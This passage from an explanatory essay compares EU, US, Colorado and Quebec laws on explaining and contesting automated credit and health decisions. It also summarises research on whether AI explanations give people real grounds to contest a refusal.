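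Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a right to ask the operator for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the act's Annex III and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because Article 18 of the directive already provides that right.

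That leaves Article 86 more useful for some other decisions, such as pricing health insurance, which is also in Annex III. Most diagnostic software is not in that annex. The act treats it as high-risk because it is a medical device, so Article 86 gives a patient no right to an explanation of what the software contributed.

It is not entirely clear when the right in Article 86 starts to apply. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for Annex III systems, including those for credit assessment, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the act from those obligations, and the act's original general start date was 2 August 2026, so someone could argue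 that the right already applies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for that category are among those postponed. People would be unwise to count on it before December 2027.

### Reasons and corrections in the United States

US lenders have a narrower, much older duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The duty is the same whether a loan officer or a neural network assessed the application.

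The CFPB used to explain in circulars how this duty applied to lenders that use AI. A lender could not excuse vague reasons by saying its model was too complex to explain, or pick the nearest phrase from a standard form if that phrase was inaccurate. The agency withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025. Refused applicants are still entitled by statute to specific reasons, but they can no longer cite current CFPB guidance on how the duty applies to complex models.

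The Colorado General Assembly has gone further with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which rewrote the state's earlier AI law. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology in consequential decisions*. It covers decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as lending, housing and employment, if an automated system materially influenced them.

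An operator has to tell people beforehand that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against them, the operator has 30 days to describe in plain language what the system contributed. It must also explain within that time how they can find out the system's name and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the system used. People can then ask how to obtain their data and correct factual errors. They can also ask for a human review, which the operator must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

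Under the act, the reviewer must have the training to conduct that review and the authority to overturn the decision. They must look at the available primary evidence and may not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the main factors behind the output.

However, the act does not require operators to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". Suppose the applicant with 250 points finds that the lender used an old card balance of $8,000 when they owed only $4,000. They can have the balance corrected, but they can't demand that the score be changed, even though the right balance would earn them 290 points and clear the cut-off of 280. To benefit, they need the lender to run the scorecard again or a reviewer to reconsider the refusal.

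A lender can use its federal refusal notice to meet Colorado's notice requirements if the notice contains everything the state requires. The lender may withhold trade secrets but must tell the applicant when it does. This rule is weaker than the European one, under which an authority or court decides what stays secret.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, and operators usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for this work in 2026–27, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time post. Most operators will probably never face a case, so the attorney general's rules on disclosure and correction, due by 1 January 2027, will matter a good deal.

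The act also exempts "classroom personalization" as a low-stakes or routine use, as long as it doesn't materially affect access to education. Most tutoring systems that choose a student's next exercise would be exempt, though Conati and colleagues argued that such choices can have lasting effects on a student.

### Patients whose doctor makes the decision

A patient whose doctor consulted a sepsis alert has fewer rights to an explanation than a borrower whom a computer refused. Under the GDPR, this is because the borrower's additional rights apply only to "solely" automated decisions, which excludes a decision the doctor makes after weighing the alert against an examination. The patient can still obtain a copy of their data and have errors corrected, because those rights don't depend on who made the decision.

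Quebec has made a similar choice in a law specific to health care. Section 65 of its Law 5, in force since July 2024, applies when a health or social services body makes a decision "based exclusively on automated processing" of information it holds. The body must tell the patient that the decision is fully automated. If the patient asks, it must also disclose the information it used and the reasons, main factors and parameters behind the decision. It must also tell a patient who asks about their right to have that information corrected. The patient must be able to put their case to a staff member or professional who can review the decision.

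These rights are strong, but few patients are likely to use them. *The Right to Explanation in AI* (Noë, Bouhouita-Guermech and Zawati, 2025) points out that hospitals mostly use AI as a second opinion. Read literally, section 65 would therefore exclude triage tools and diagnostic aids.

A sensible argument for the limit is that doctors already have to tell patients the nature, purpose and possible consequences of a treatment, and are responsible for the choice. Noë and colleagues compare AI with a blood test, whose purpose doctors explain without describing how the laboratory works. Unlike a patient with a doctor, a borrower refused by software may have nobody to question.

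That argument holds only if the doctor really made the decision. Clinicians who saw a biased model's advice did worse than they had alone, so a doctor's involvement does not prove that the judgement was independent. European guidance on the GDPR requires human oversight to be more than "a token gesture" and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

Noë and colleagues also apply the reasoning of the SCHUFA case to medicine. Doctors would then have to show that the system was not the pivotal factor, for example by reaching their own diagnosis before looking at its output. This would take much of the time AI is supposed to save. It might still be good for patients, since people who judge a case before seeing advice tend to rely less on bad advice.

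A law can avoid the difficulty by covering systems that assist with a decision. France gives people a right to an explanation when a public body makes an administrative decision "on the basis of an algorithmic treatment". A proposed Canadian federal law would have covered technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement in commercial settings, but it lapsed in January 2025.

Noë and colleagues doubt that broader wording would work in medicine. They argue that a right to explanation is either a gesture to calm the public or a burden that will hold back useful technology, with "no middle ground". But most of what section 65 requires would be manageable for assisted decisions too. A hospital can list the information a system used without asking a doctor to explain a neural network, and the system's supplier could provide the main factors. Ploug and Holm's proposal, which reserves the details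 for patients who want to contest the result, is also a middle ground.

Colorado's act entitles patients to even less. Most of it does not apply to health-care providers and health plans covered by the federal health privacy law, or to medical devices that the FDA oversees. Those providers and plans have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and have to explain more only if a system helps decide whether a patient qualifies for financial assistance. If a health plan stopped paying for a patient's rehabilitation because of a predicted length of stay, the act would probably not require the plan to explain the prediction.

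### How much control each law gives

The table compares these laws with the four degrees of control in open learner models. The matches are approximate because none of the laws was written with learner models in mind.

| Law | What the person can find out | What they can do | Nearest degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, for solely automated decisions | Their data and how the operator used them | Correct data, give their view, contest the decision before a person | Inspectable, with some negotiation |
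| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The logic, risks and effects of automated processing in the assessment | Give their view, ask for human intervention and a review | Inspectable, with some negotiation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Nothing further under this article | Partly inspectable |
| US federal credit law | The main reasons for a refusal, and their credit file | Dispute entries in the file | Persuadable for facts, with the model closed |
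| Colorado, from 2027 | The system's role, and the data used | Correct facts, ask for a human review | Persuadable for facts, but not for scores |
| Quebec's Law 5, for exclusively automated decisions | The information used, the reasons, and the main factors and parameters | Correct information, put their case to someone who can review the decision | Closest to negotiated |

None of these laws lets people overwrite an estimate, which fits the evidence from education. They don't let people negotiate on equal terms either. European law lets a borrower state a view, but the lender decides what to do with it.

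None of these laws requires an operator to set a new test, so the persuadable learner model has no exact counterpart in medicine or credit. A borrower or patient has to provide documents instead. Documents can correct a wrong card balance, but they are little help to someone whose risk the model has overestimated from correct data.

### Whether a lawful explanation is enough to contest a decision

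An explanation can meet a legal standard without giving the person good grounds to object. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set out mathematically what different kinds of evidence can establish. They start from a lender that wants to approve an applicant if

p(x) > τ

Here x stands for the true facts about the applicant, p(x) is the real probability that someone with those facts will repay, and τ is the lender's threshold for approval. The lender has only an estimate of p and a record of x, and either can be wrong. Suppose τ is 93 per cent. If the real probability for people like this applicant is 94 per cent but the model estimates 92, the lender will refuse a loan that it should grant by its own standard.

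Freiesleben and colleagues prove that common explanation methods can't establish such an error, even when people combine them with sound intuitions. For example, an applicant on the invented scorecard uses 51 per cent of their card limits and is refused with 270 points. They learn from a counterfactual explanation that at 50 per cent they would have had 290 points and been approved. They may reasonably say that two such similar people should get the same answer. If so, the lender is wrong about one of the two cases, but the right answer may be to refuse both.

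LIME gives even weaker grounds. If it indicates that asking for a larger loan would *raise* the chance of approval, the model is probably wrong about someone similar to the applicant, but the refusal itself may still be correct.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The simplest is a wrong entry in the applicant's data, if the model would have approved the applicant with the correct entry. To find such errors, people need to see their data and be able to try other values in the model.

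An applicant may also have relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as a hospital stay that explains a missed payment. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that giving an ideal model more facts never increases its mistakes on average. Lenders usually have no such model for unusual facts, so the applicant has to persuade someone that the evidence matters.

The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models. A developer makes some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about one person. Suppose a lender trains 20 such models, and 13 would refuse the applicant while seven would approve. The chance that a model picked at random gets this applicant wrong is then at least

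min(7/20, 13/20) = 0.35

The 35 per cent figure shows that the outcome depended partly on an arbitrary choice, which gives the applicant a good reason to ask for a person to review the case. It does not mean that the refusal has a 35 per cent chance of being wrong, because if refusal is correct, the seven models that would approve are mistaken.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to all this evidence. The right to express a view fits the submission of new facts quite well. Reading the GDPR to include a right to see the results of 20 alternative models is much bolder, and the lender would have to pay to train them. The argument also depends on the lender wanting to follow its own standards and correcting a mistake once someone proves it. That may not be true of the insurers in the lawsuits over refused care.

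Huang and Grote set a lower bar, where information is enough to contest a decision if it shows a serious possibility of error that should trigger a review, even if it would not justify reversing the decision. By that standard, a counterfactual such as "You would have been approved if you were white" is very useful, because it is a strong reason to review the decision, whatever the review finds.

The operator usually chooses which counterfactual to send. Advice on getting approved next time has to mention things the person can change, but evidence of discrimination often concerns things they can't, such as race or age. A lender could follow the Court of Justice's suggestion by writing "you would have been approved with a lower card balance", without telling the borrower that a different age would also have changed the result.

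Checking for every such problem soon becomes impractical. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still reject someone if they were white or if they were a man, but would accept them if they were both. With three yes-or-no traits there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023. They propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. The limit would also make it harder to work out the whole model, though someone with no idea what went wrong could easily waste their attempts.

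In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues concluded that different areas of European law need different kinds of explanation. They also concluded that existing methods fell short of these legal requirements, especially in matching what the model did and in showing how certain the explanation was.

Górski would change the law to require a lender that refuses credit to set out the facts, the legal and contractual rules, and an argument that leads from them to the refusal. He calls technical explanations that meet legal requirements but don't help consumers a "regulatory fiction". He compares the lender to a judge, who isn't expected to describe the brain activity behind a verdict but has to give reasons, even when relying on an expert.

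A borrower could dispute a letter like that point by point, much as a student can with xOLM. But a lender could write a persuasive justification afterwards that has little to do with why its model refused the loan. A letter that cited "unstable income" when the model had reacted mainly to a short credit file would lead the borrower to dispute the wrong thing, and would not describe the principles "actually applied". The lender would have to check each reason against the model before sending the letter, for example by changing that input and seeing whether the result changes.
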